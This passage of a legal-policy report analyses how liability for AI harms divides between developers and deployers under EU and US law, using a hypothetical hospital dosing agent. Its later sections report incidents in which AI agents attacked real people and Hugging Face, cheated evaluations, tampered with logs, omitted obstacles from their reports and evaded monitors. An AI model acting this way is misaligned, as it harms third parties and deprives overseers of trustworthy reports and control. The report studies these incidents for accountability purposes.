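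The EU AI Act requires the developer, which it calls the "provider", to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (Article 14). The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, what could reduce it, which foreseeable misuses could cause harm, and what human oversight the system needs.

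Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from planted errors. The requirement that oversight be effective is stronger, because a regulator could ask for proof that overseers catch errors. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require providers to measure the rate. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, a check the Act does not require for drug orders.

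*Article 26*, which the European Commission reproduces in full, sets out the deployer's main duties. A deployer such as a hospital or bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

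Article 26 does not mention workload. A regulator could read "necessary support" to include enough time, but the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital that gives a qualified pharmacist one minute per order could therefore argue that it has complied. This argument would be much weaker if the provider's instructions specified a maximum pace, because the hospital must follow those instructions. The number of outputs a person can check in an hour may therefore be the most useful information a provider could include under Article 13.

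### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer legally becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that licensed a general office assistant and began using it to triage emergency patients would become a provider in the third way. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended Act, this includes explaining known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing.

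The original provider can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its product in a hospital. But it allows a developer to put one sentence in its terms, go on selling to hospitals and withhold what it knows about the system's failures. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

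The hypothetical hospital built the agent and put it into service for its own use. If it did so under its own name, it already meets the Act's definition of a provider, so Article 25 is not needed to make it one. It is also the deployer, so it has to both write the instructions and follow them. The developer is the provider of the underlying model.

The agent may not be high-risk at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary drug orders, so the agent would be high-risk only if it qualified as a medical device that needs outside assessment. European device law has separate rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses only on its own premises, and these generally don't require an outside assessor. The same agent could therefore be high-risk if a company sold it to a hundred hospitals, but not if one hospital built it for itself.

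### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. The rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the hospital introduces its agent in 2026 and leaves the design alone, the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 may never apply to it, but a significant design change would trigger them, even if it improved the agent.

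One training duty already applies to both providers and deployers. It used to require them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. The July amendment requires them only to take measures that "support the development" of that understanding, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What model developers must tell those who build on them

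Companies that build on a general-purpose model depend on its developer for information. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required the developer to give them documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

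An annex lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the origin of its training data. The list does not include error rates by subject or any evidence about how well people catch the model's mistakes. A hospital could receive everything on the list and still not know that one proposed dose in 200 would be wrong. The hospital could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without such figures, but the developer may not have them for a use it never tested.

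The Act does not compensate the injured patient. If the hospital or the developer breaks the Act's rules, the immediate result is a fine or an order from a regulator. The patient's claim depends on liability law, where a breach of the Act can serve as evidence.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble names developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally, so a bank that lost money on an AI system's advice could not claim under it.

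A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient does not have to prove that a safer design existed, as a truck driver in Texas would. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn after sale.

Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence for software under their control, including software they can update. If the developer updates its model and the new version starts misreading kidney results, it cannot escape liability by showing that the model was sound when the hospital bought it. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

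The developer might instead use the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For an AI model, the defence could succeed if a court describes the defect as the particular overdose, which nobody could have predicted, but fail if the court describes it as the model's tendency to sometimes produce wrong figures, which everyone in the industry knows about. The broader description seems more natural, because a product's defect is usually a tendency to fail rather than a single failure. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

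### Easier proof for the injured person

An injured person usually cannot inspect a model or the company's test results. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence in the defendant's possession. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
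- An "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the harm.

A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions.

The third presumption contrasts sharply with *Ford v. Ledesma*, in which the Texas court held that a product's failure is generally not enough to prove a defect. If the pharmacy agent proposed a hundred times the normal dose, a European court might well call that an obvious malfunction. A dose that was wrong only because of the patient's poor kidney function would be harder to classify, and a hurried pharmacist would be more likely to miss it.

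If a high-risk system's design made effective oversight impossible, the patient could use that breach of Article 14 of the AI Act to establish a defect under the directive's second presumption. The EU has postponed Article 14 for medical devices until August 2028, so injured patients cannot yet rely on it in this way, although other safety rules may support the same presumption in the meantime.

Record-keeping is another weak point. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. A hospital could meet the six-month minimum and still delete the approval times from a shift in which a patient died before anyone asked for them.

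### The missed check and the victim's own fault

Under the directive, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, even if that mistake came last. The liability can be reduced if the victim was partly at fault. The pharmacist is a third party and the patient did nothing wrong, so a developer whose defective model helped cause the overdose must compensate the patient for the full loss.

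In *Benavides*, neither victim was driving the car, and Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under the directive's rule, the same finding of a defect would have made Tesla liable to them for up to the full $129 million, and Tesla would then have had to recover the driver's share from him. However, the directive provides only for compensation, and most of what Tesla owes is punitive damages.

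In Europe, the human check still matters, but mostly when a court decides whether the model is defective. The developer can argue that a model gives all the safety anyone is entitled to expect if people must check its output and it comes with clear instructions to do so. The patient can reply that courts must consider foreseeable use, and that hurried approval is foreseeable. Evidence about how often people miss errors would decide much of this dispute. If the developer loses, it cannot then reduce the damages it owes the patient by arguing that the pharmacist was careless.

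Under the directive, several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same harm. The company that makes the final product is liable for defects in its components. The component's maker is liable too, unless the defect came from the final product's design or from the final manufacturer's instructions. Here the hospital built the final product, the agent, and the developer supplied a component, the model. The developer can therefore point to the hospital's design if the patient claims that the agent should have had a hard limit on doses, but not if the patient claims that the model misread a kidney result.

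The directive also treats a party that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, which could make the hospital liable without fault. This rule applies only if the hospital first used the agent "in the course of a commercial activity". A private hospital that charges for treatment probably meets that condition, but a tax-funded public hospital has a better argument that it does not.

### Twenty-seven national laws

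The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May. The 1985 law still governs older products, so a single overdose could fall under both laws. For example, if the developer released its model in October 2026 and the hospital first used its agent in January 2027, the new rules would cover the agent but possibly not the model.

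Each of the 27 member states must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December. When Reed Smith reviewed their progress with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so a patient injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

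The directive does not cover a deployer that only uses a product somebody else made. If the hospital had bought a finished agent, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national fault rules, such as the German ones Mayrhofer describes. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europe has therefore made it easier to sue AI developers, but not the deployers who set the pace of human review.

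### American statutes

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

AB 316 would change little in the pharmacy case. Neither the hospital nor the developer needs to argue that the agent acted on its own, because a pharmacist approved the order. Each would blame the other or the pharmacist, and the statute allows both arguments. It matters more for agents that act without anyone's approval.

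Colorado's 2024 AI law explicitly separates the duties of developers and deployers. As enacted, it required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to give deployers documentation. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and faced continuing pressure to rewrite it, so the original text illustrates how a legislature might divide these duties but may not reflect what binds companies today. That text concerned discrimination and left enforcement to the attorney general, so a patient given the wrong dose could not have sued under it.

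### Whether AI software is a product in America

American courts have no general rule that software is a product. If a model is not a product, a patient suing the developer must usually prove that the developer was careless.

An aviation precedent supports the patient's case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one.

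More recent rulings have also differed. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey judges used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. A man released under that system had allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot app had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

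Like the risk score, the pharmacy agent gives a professional a recommendation, in this case a dose. But it seems closer to a chart, because it performs a narrow technical task with direct physical consequences. The patient's case would be stronger if it focused on the agent's design, such as the missing dose limit, rather than on the wrong dose. In the United States, though, that is mainly an argument against the hospital.

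### Two rulings on who answers for an AI system

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a developer can be directly answerable for decisions that its customers appear to make. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims against Workday as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. In 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.

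The judge relied on anti-discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so her reasoning does not transfer directly to a drug overdose. But it suggests that a court may look at who really makes a decision. If a hospital's pharmacists almost never reject the AI agent's proposals, a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital has delegated the decision. That argument would hurt the hospital more than the developer, because the hospital built the agent.

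The clearest ruling on deployers comes from a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly said that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

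Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. A deployer therefore cannot assume that the public will catch its chatbot's errors. But the small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The company that built the chatbot was also not a party, so the tribunal had no reason to divide the blame between it and Air Canada.

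### What developers' contracts say

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 put most of the risk on the customer. They made the customer responsible for judging whether an output suited the customer's purpose, including by human review where appropriate. They disclaimed any promise that outputs would be accurate, and generally capped the developer's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The developers promised to cover some claims against their customers, mainly for infringing intellectual property rather than for injuring people.

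The rules on oversight were in separate usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in areas such as healthcare, but only when those outputs went directly to consumers. Both policies specify who must be involved but not how much time that person needs or how many errors they may miss, so the invented hospital could comply even if its pharmacist approved an order every minute.

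A cap can leave the hospital with most of the developer's share. Suppose the contract caps the developer's liability at the $300,000 the hospital pays it each year, and a jury again puts the developer's share of the $10 million at $3 million. The patient collects everything from the hospital. If the cap covers the hospital's claim for the developer's share, the hospital recovers $300,000 and bears $9.7 million. If the hospital had also promised to cover any claims arising from its own application, the developer might recover from the hospital whatever the developer had paid the patient.

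The cap does not normally bind the patient, and the directive forbids any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability toward the injured person. The cap therefore protects the developer only against claims by the hospital, and the developer's right to recover money from the hospital is worthless if the hospital is bankrupt. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate a higher cap. A small hospital usually has to accept the standard terms, although it is the customer least able to absorb the loss.

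One argument for such caps is that a developer that earns a fraction of a cent from each proposed order cannot insure every hospital against a $10 million claim at that price. Another is that the hospital controls the staffing. But the cap is the same whether the model or the pace the hospital set caused the harm, so the developer has little contractual reason to reduce errors that only it can fix.

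### The same overdose in Europe and America

Suppose the patient proves that a defect in the model contributed to the overdose, and a court again assigns 55% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the developer and 15% to the pharmacist. The table compares the new European directive with the law of an American state with several-only liability.

| Question | European Union | Several-only US state |
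|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Yes | Uncertain |
| What does the developer owe the patient? | Up to $10 million | $3 million |
| What does the patient lose if the hospital and pharmacist cannot pay? | Nothing | $7 million |
| Could the patient win punitive damages? | Not under the directive | Yes, for serious misconduct |

The gap is smaller in American states with joint and several liability, where the developer could also owe the full $10 million. The developer would still have a better chance there than in Europe of avoiding liability altogether, by persuading the court that its model is not a product and that it took reasonable care.

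If the model met every reasonable expectation and the real problem was the agent's lack of a dose limit, the developer would probably owe nothing in Europe, because the hospital designed the agent. A private European hospital could be strictly liable as the agent's manufacturer, however careful it had been. American courts usually treat hospitals as service providers, not sellers of the products they use on patients, so the patient would have to prove that the hospital or its pharmacist was negligent.

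If the only fault was the pace of one order a minute, neither system's product rules would do much to help the patient, who would have to prove negligence in the United States or rely on national fault law in Europe.

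## Where frontier models blur the line between design and use

To divide the blame for the pharmacy's overdose, a court has to decide which failures came from the model's design and which from the hospital's use of it. This is usually possible with aircraft and medical devices because they have a defined use, change little after approval, have been tested by the maker with representative users, and pass to the buyer's control at a clear hand-over. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not fully meet any of these conditions.

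### Four conditions for a boundary

The label on Charles Riegel's balloon catheter set clear limits on its use, so it was clear that his doctor had exceeded them. A general-purpose model has no such label. The developer's usage policy forbids some uses, but hospitals, law firms and schools can use the model for almost anything else. The developer can't test all those uses, and because the model has no particular purpose, it is hard to accuse a hospital of misusing it.

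A developer can still define a use through its marketing. If its sales staff show hospitals how to order drugs with the model, a court could treat drug ordering as an intended use that the developer should have tested. A developer that never mentions medicine can more plausibly argue that the hospital alone chose the use.

An AI agent's design is less stable than an aircraft's because both the developer and the deployer can change it. An airline doesn't rewrite its aircraft's flight-control software, and the maker needs the regulator's approval for a significant design change. A hospital that deploys an agent writes its prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every order), connects tools such as a search of patients' records, and decides what the agent may do without approval. The developer can also replace the model itself. EU law addresses the deployer's changes,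 since a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

An update that reduces a model's errors can still do more harm if the remaining errors are harder to catch. Suppose the pharmacist catches 60% of the agent's three wrong orders per shift, rejecting 1.8 on average and letting 1.2 through. An update then halves the wrong orders to 1.5, but these are subtle enough that the pharmacist catches only 10% of them, and 1.35 get through. The developer sees half as many mistakes, and the hospital sees rejections fall from 1.8 per shift to 0.15. Both would probably take this for progress, and only a new test with planted errors would show that more wrong orders were reaching patients. The developer should therefore announce updates in advance, and the hospital should retest before it switches.

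It is also harder to guarantee that a frontier model's users have been tested. Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a pharmacist, a paralegal or nobody will check its output. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that people in the loop usually don't know the range of decisions a system can make or the ways it can malfunction, so they can't intervene knowledgeably. A developer can do more about this when it also supplies the screen on which people approve the output. Anthropic makes the coding tool that testers were using, so it could measure how often they refused a dangerous command, but it can't easily run the same test on an approval screen that a hospital built.

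Finally, there may be no clear hand-over from developer to deployer. When a hospital uses a model through an online interface, its software sends each request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can often see how fast requests arrive, slow them down, filter the answers or suspend the customer, whereas Boeing could not have switched off MCAS during Flight 610. This continuing control is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for what happens after the sale, and the EU's product liability directive already removes one defence because of it. But a hospital may insist, for privacy reasons, that the developer keep no records. And a developer that lets anyone download its model gives up most of this control, which makes it more like an ordinary parts supplier.

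### The rule for component suppliers

American law, as stated in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, holds a component's supplier liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. A company that supplied a sound component and took no part in the design is not liable, even if the finished product is dangerous. Without this limit, a maker of switches would have to review the design of every machine that used them.

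A medical device case shows how much protection the rule can give. In the 1980s a company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon, which it bought from DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, but in 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in *In re TMJ Implants*. Teflon had many safe uses, and the danger came from Vitek's decision to put it in a joint that bears heavy loads. DuPont had also warned Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use. The patients therefore had no claim against DuPont, and Vitek, the company at fault, could not pay them.

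To apply this rule to a model, a court has to decide what makes a model sound. A valve is sound if it holds the pressure in its specification. A model that is wrong once in 200 answers may be excellent for drafting letters but unacceptable for drug doses, so its soundness depends on a use that the supplier supposedly does not have to study. By the reasoning in the DuPont case, the hospital had to judge whether that error rate was tolerable for drug orders, which it could do only if it measured the rate or the developer disclosed it. A flaw that causes trouble in almost any use, such as misreading decimal points, is easier to treat as a defect in the model.

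Whether a developer "substantially participated" depends on what it did for the customer. The Restatement's commentary gives examples such as designing a component specifically for the buyer's product, or helping to modify that product to accept the component. Technical advice alone is not enough. A developer that only sold access to its model and published documentation would therefore probably escape liability for the hospital's agent, but one whose engineers wrote the hospital's prompt, or trained the model further on the hospital's past orders, probably would not.

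Toolkits for building agents are harder to classify. If the hospital's approval screen came from the developer's toolkit and hid the kidney result behind an extra click, the developer designed part of the human check. A court could treat the screen as a defective component or as evidence that the developer took part in the integration, and in either case the developer could not claim to have supplied only a model.

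The rule also fits poorly with a component that its supplier keeps running and updating. A patient's lawyer could argue that this work makes the developer a continuing participant in the hospital's product. The developer would reply that maintaining a part is different from designing the machine around it. That reply is convincing as long as the model stays the same, but a new version is in effect a new component, and the developer should be responsible for any defect it introduces. If the new version is sound by itself but works badly with the hospital's old prompt, responsibility should depend on whether the developer gave the hospital enough notice to test the two together.

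### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

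Nine of those ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that AISI had run 43 times. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer, who worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic and had never agreed to supervise an AI system, prevented the damage by refusing the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

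If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had harmed the project's users, much of the case against AISI, the deployer, would have come from its own account. In some runs, a badly configured task led the agent to treat going beyond the permitted scope as the only way to succeed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to act against people on the internet, and it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a test. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. A hospital that keeps its old staffing after switching to a new model makes a similar mistake.

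AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. An operator can make such changes without altering the model.

But the model's own behaviour also contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the incident in a simulation without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers edited this summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in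 every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person.

When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 samples but continued in the other 3. AISI's failure to give such an instruction therefore mattered, but Anthropic could not argue that a clear instruction would have been enough. The test is an imperfect guide to either point because deployers would normally put such limits in their main instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

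The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unauthorised target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5. The models faced the same scenarios, so the deployer's choices can't explain these differences. However, only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included written reasoning that the scenario might be testing its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended), and newer Anthropic models recognised such tests much more often. Some of the newer models' improvement may therefore come from recognising tests more often, and they might behave worse in real use.

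Neither organisation puts all the blame on the other. AISI (2026) treats weak security around the test and failures of alignment as separate contributing causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists as causes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems are "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches unsound conclusions that justify continuing with its task, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in documents published with earlier models. A victim's lawyer could use those documents to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen this kind of conduct, and Anthropic could use them to argue that AISI had fair warning.

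The missing classifiers further complicate the division of responsibility. A buyer who removes a safety guard usually weakens any later claim against the maker, but AISI could switch the classifiers off because developers trusted it as a testing partner, so both sides had accepted the risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that generally released models such as Fable 5 include these classifiers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without them to invited customers that do defensive security work. Those customers have to provide some of the protection that Fable 5 buyers get from Anthropic, so the line between design and use is different for each product.

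If users of the software project had been harmed, both organisations could reasonably have received a substantial share of the blame. The agent could not have contacted anyone without internet access, and a model that behaved like Opus 5.5 might not have attacked. AISI should probably bear a larger share than an ordinary customer would, because it was testing for dangerous abilities and had turned the filters off to do so.

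### When a model leaves out what went wrong

A less dramatic problem, a model's failure to report what blocked its work, is more relevant to the pharmacy. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool, Codex, that substantially reduced these omissions.

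It is unclear whether the defect is in the model or in the software around it. The model produces the omissions by default, so a customer that uses it without Codex's instructions gets them too. That suggests a defect in the model. But if a few lines of text remove most of the problem, a developer could argue that the model is sound and that anyone who builds a product from it should supply the instructions it needs.

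The distinction hardly matters for Codex, because OpenAI makes both the model and the tool, but it does matter for a hospital that builds its own agent on a developer's model. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy agent can't open a patient's latest kidney result, uses last year's instead and proposes a dose without mentioning the problem. The pharmacist sees an ordinary order with a kidney result beside it. If the developer knew that a simple instruction would usually make the model report the missing result, it should have told its customers. Failing to tell them looks like a warning defect, even if the model counts as sound.

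If the developer told the hospital and the hospital ignored the advice, most of the blame moves to the hospital. The hospital could also have used ordinary software to check whether the latest result had loaded and block the order if it had not. That is better protection than instructing the model, because an instruction reduces omissions without eliminating them. The Therac-25 needed a similar safeguard that worked independently of the software that had failed.

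Timing affects how a patient could use the developer's improvement in court. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a patient generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. The rule doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, so a patient who received an overdose in 2027 could cite the November 2026 instructions as evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem and had a cheap way to reduce it.

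### One company as developer and operator

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had both built the agents and was running them, so it could not blame a customer's staffing or settings.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The agents were supposed to work in separate, isolated environments, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that their main aim seemed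 to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state doesn't need to separate design from use to make this argument, because OpenAI was responsible for both. The court has not yet ruled.

The distinction still matters to engineers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Alignment is mainly the developer's job, while the other three are mostly tasks for whoever runs the system. If an independent company had been running the agents, it and OpenAI could have argued for years over which of these measures had failed. When one company is both developer and deployer, the victim avoids that dispute. But holding both roles did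 not prevent the break-in, even though it gave OpenAI all the incentives and technical controls that the law usually has to divide between two companies.

It also leaves one company in control of the evidence. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of the investigators' report, three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, focusing mostly on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact what they published, although they stated that any redactions important to their conclusions were marked. They could not run their own tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

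The investigation of Mythos 5 had an advantage here because AISI and Anthropic compared findings, then published separate accounts, and each had some reason to point out the other's mistakes. When developer and deployer are separate, a dispute between them can bring out evidence that a single company might keep to itself. A court order for documents can recover some of that evidence, but the victim has to sue to get one.

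### Overseers who depend on the system's own account

Unlike a cockpit instrument, which displays a measurement, a language model can write an account of its own work for the person who has to check it. That account can leave out a problem or make a wrong answer sound reasonable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. Recent models also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions when testers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes.

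Developers have noticed the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor it through its written reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it said the reasoning remained legible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

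One reply is that misleading instruments are an old problem in aviation. The 737 MAX gave pilots conflicting alerts, and the stall warning on Flight 447 could restart when the pilot responded correctly. In both cases, competent pilots received misleading information during an emergency, and investigators were able to criticise the design without a new theory of responsibility.

If a maker knows that users will rely on a display, it should be legally responsible when the display misleads competent people, and the same can apply to a model's explanations. But the engineering problem is harder with models. A fixed rule silenced Flight 447's stall warning at very low speeds, and engineers could find and change that rule. In aircraft, a second sensor can also often reveal that the first is wrong. A model's explanation comes from the same process as its mistake, and a second copy of the model may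 make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's unsound reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

This evidence doesn't prove that a pharmacy agent would mislead its pharmacist, because AISI's testers had told the models to escape and Mythos 5 was working on a hacking task. But the evidence does affect how a court should judge the pharmacist. A pharmacist who ignores an accurate warning deserves more blame than one who reads a convincing explanation that doesn't mention that the kidney result is missing. The hospital can reduce the danger by taking the patient's data directly from the record rather than from the model's summary.

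### Can another model prove that a safer design was feasible?

In most American design cases, the plaintiff has to point to a reasonable alternative design, and competing products are an obvious source. In *Benavides*, for example, the plaintiffs pointed to Cadillac's restriction on where drivers could use its system. Plaintiffs could compare AI models in the same way.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which makes it hard to argue that frequent cheating is unavoidable in current models.

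Google's larger model cheated about an eighth as often as Flash, so Google would have trouble arguing that a safer design required a rival's secret training methods. It could still argue that Flash is its faster, cheaper line, and that customers would lose those advantages if Flash had to match the larger model. Under the Restatement, a court would have to weigh the improvement in safety against its effect on cost and usefulness.

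The alternative must also have been feasible when the developer sold the product. A model released in November 2026 doesn't prove that anyone could have built one as reliable a year earlier. But developers keep selling access to old models for months, and each new contract could count as a new sale. The longer a developer sells a model after safer ones appear, the harder it is to argue that no safer alternative was feasible at the time of sale.

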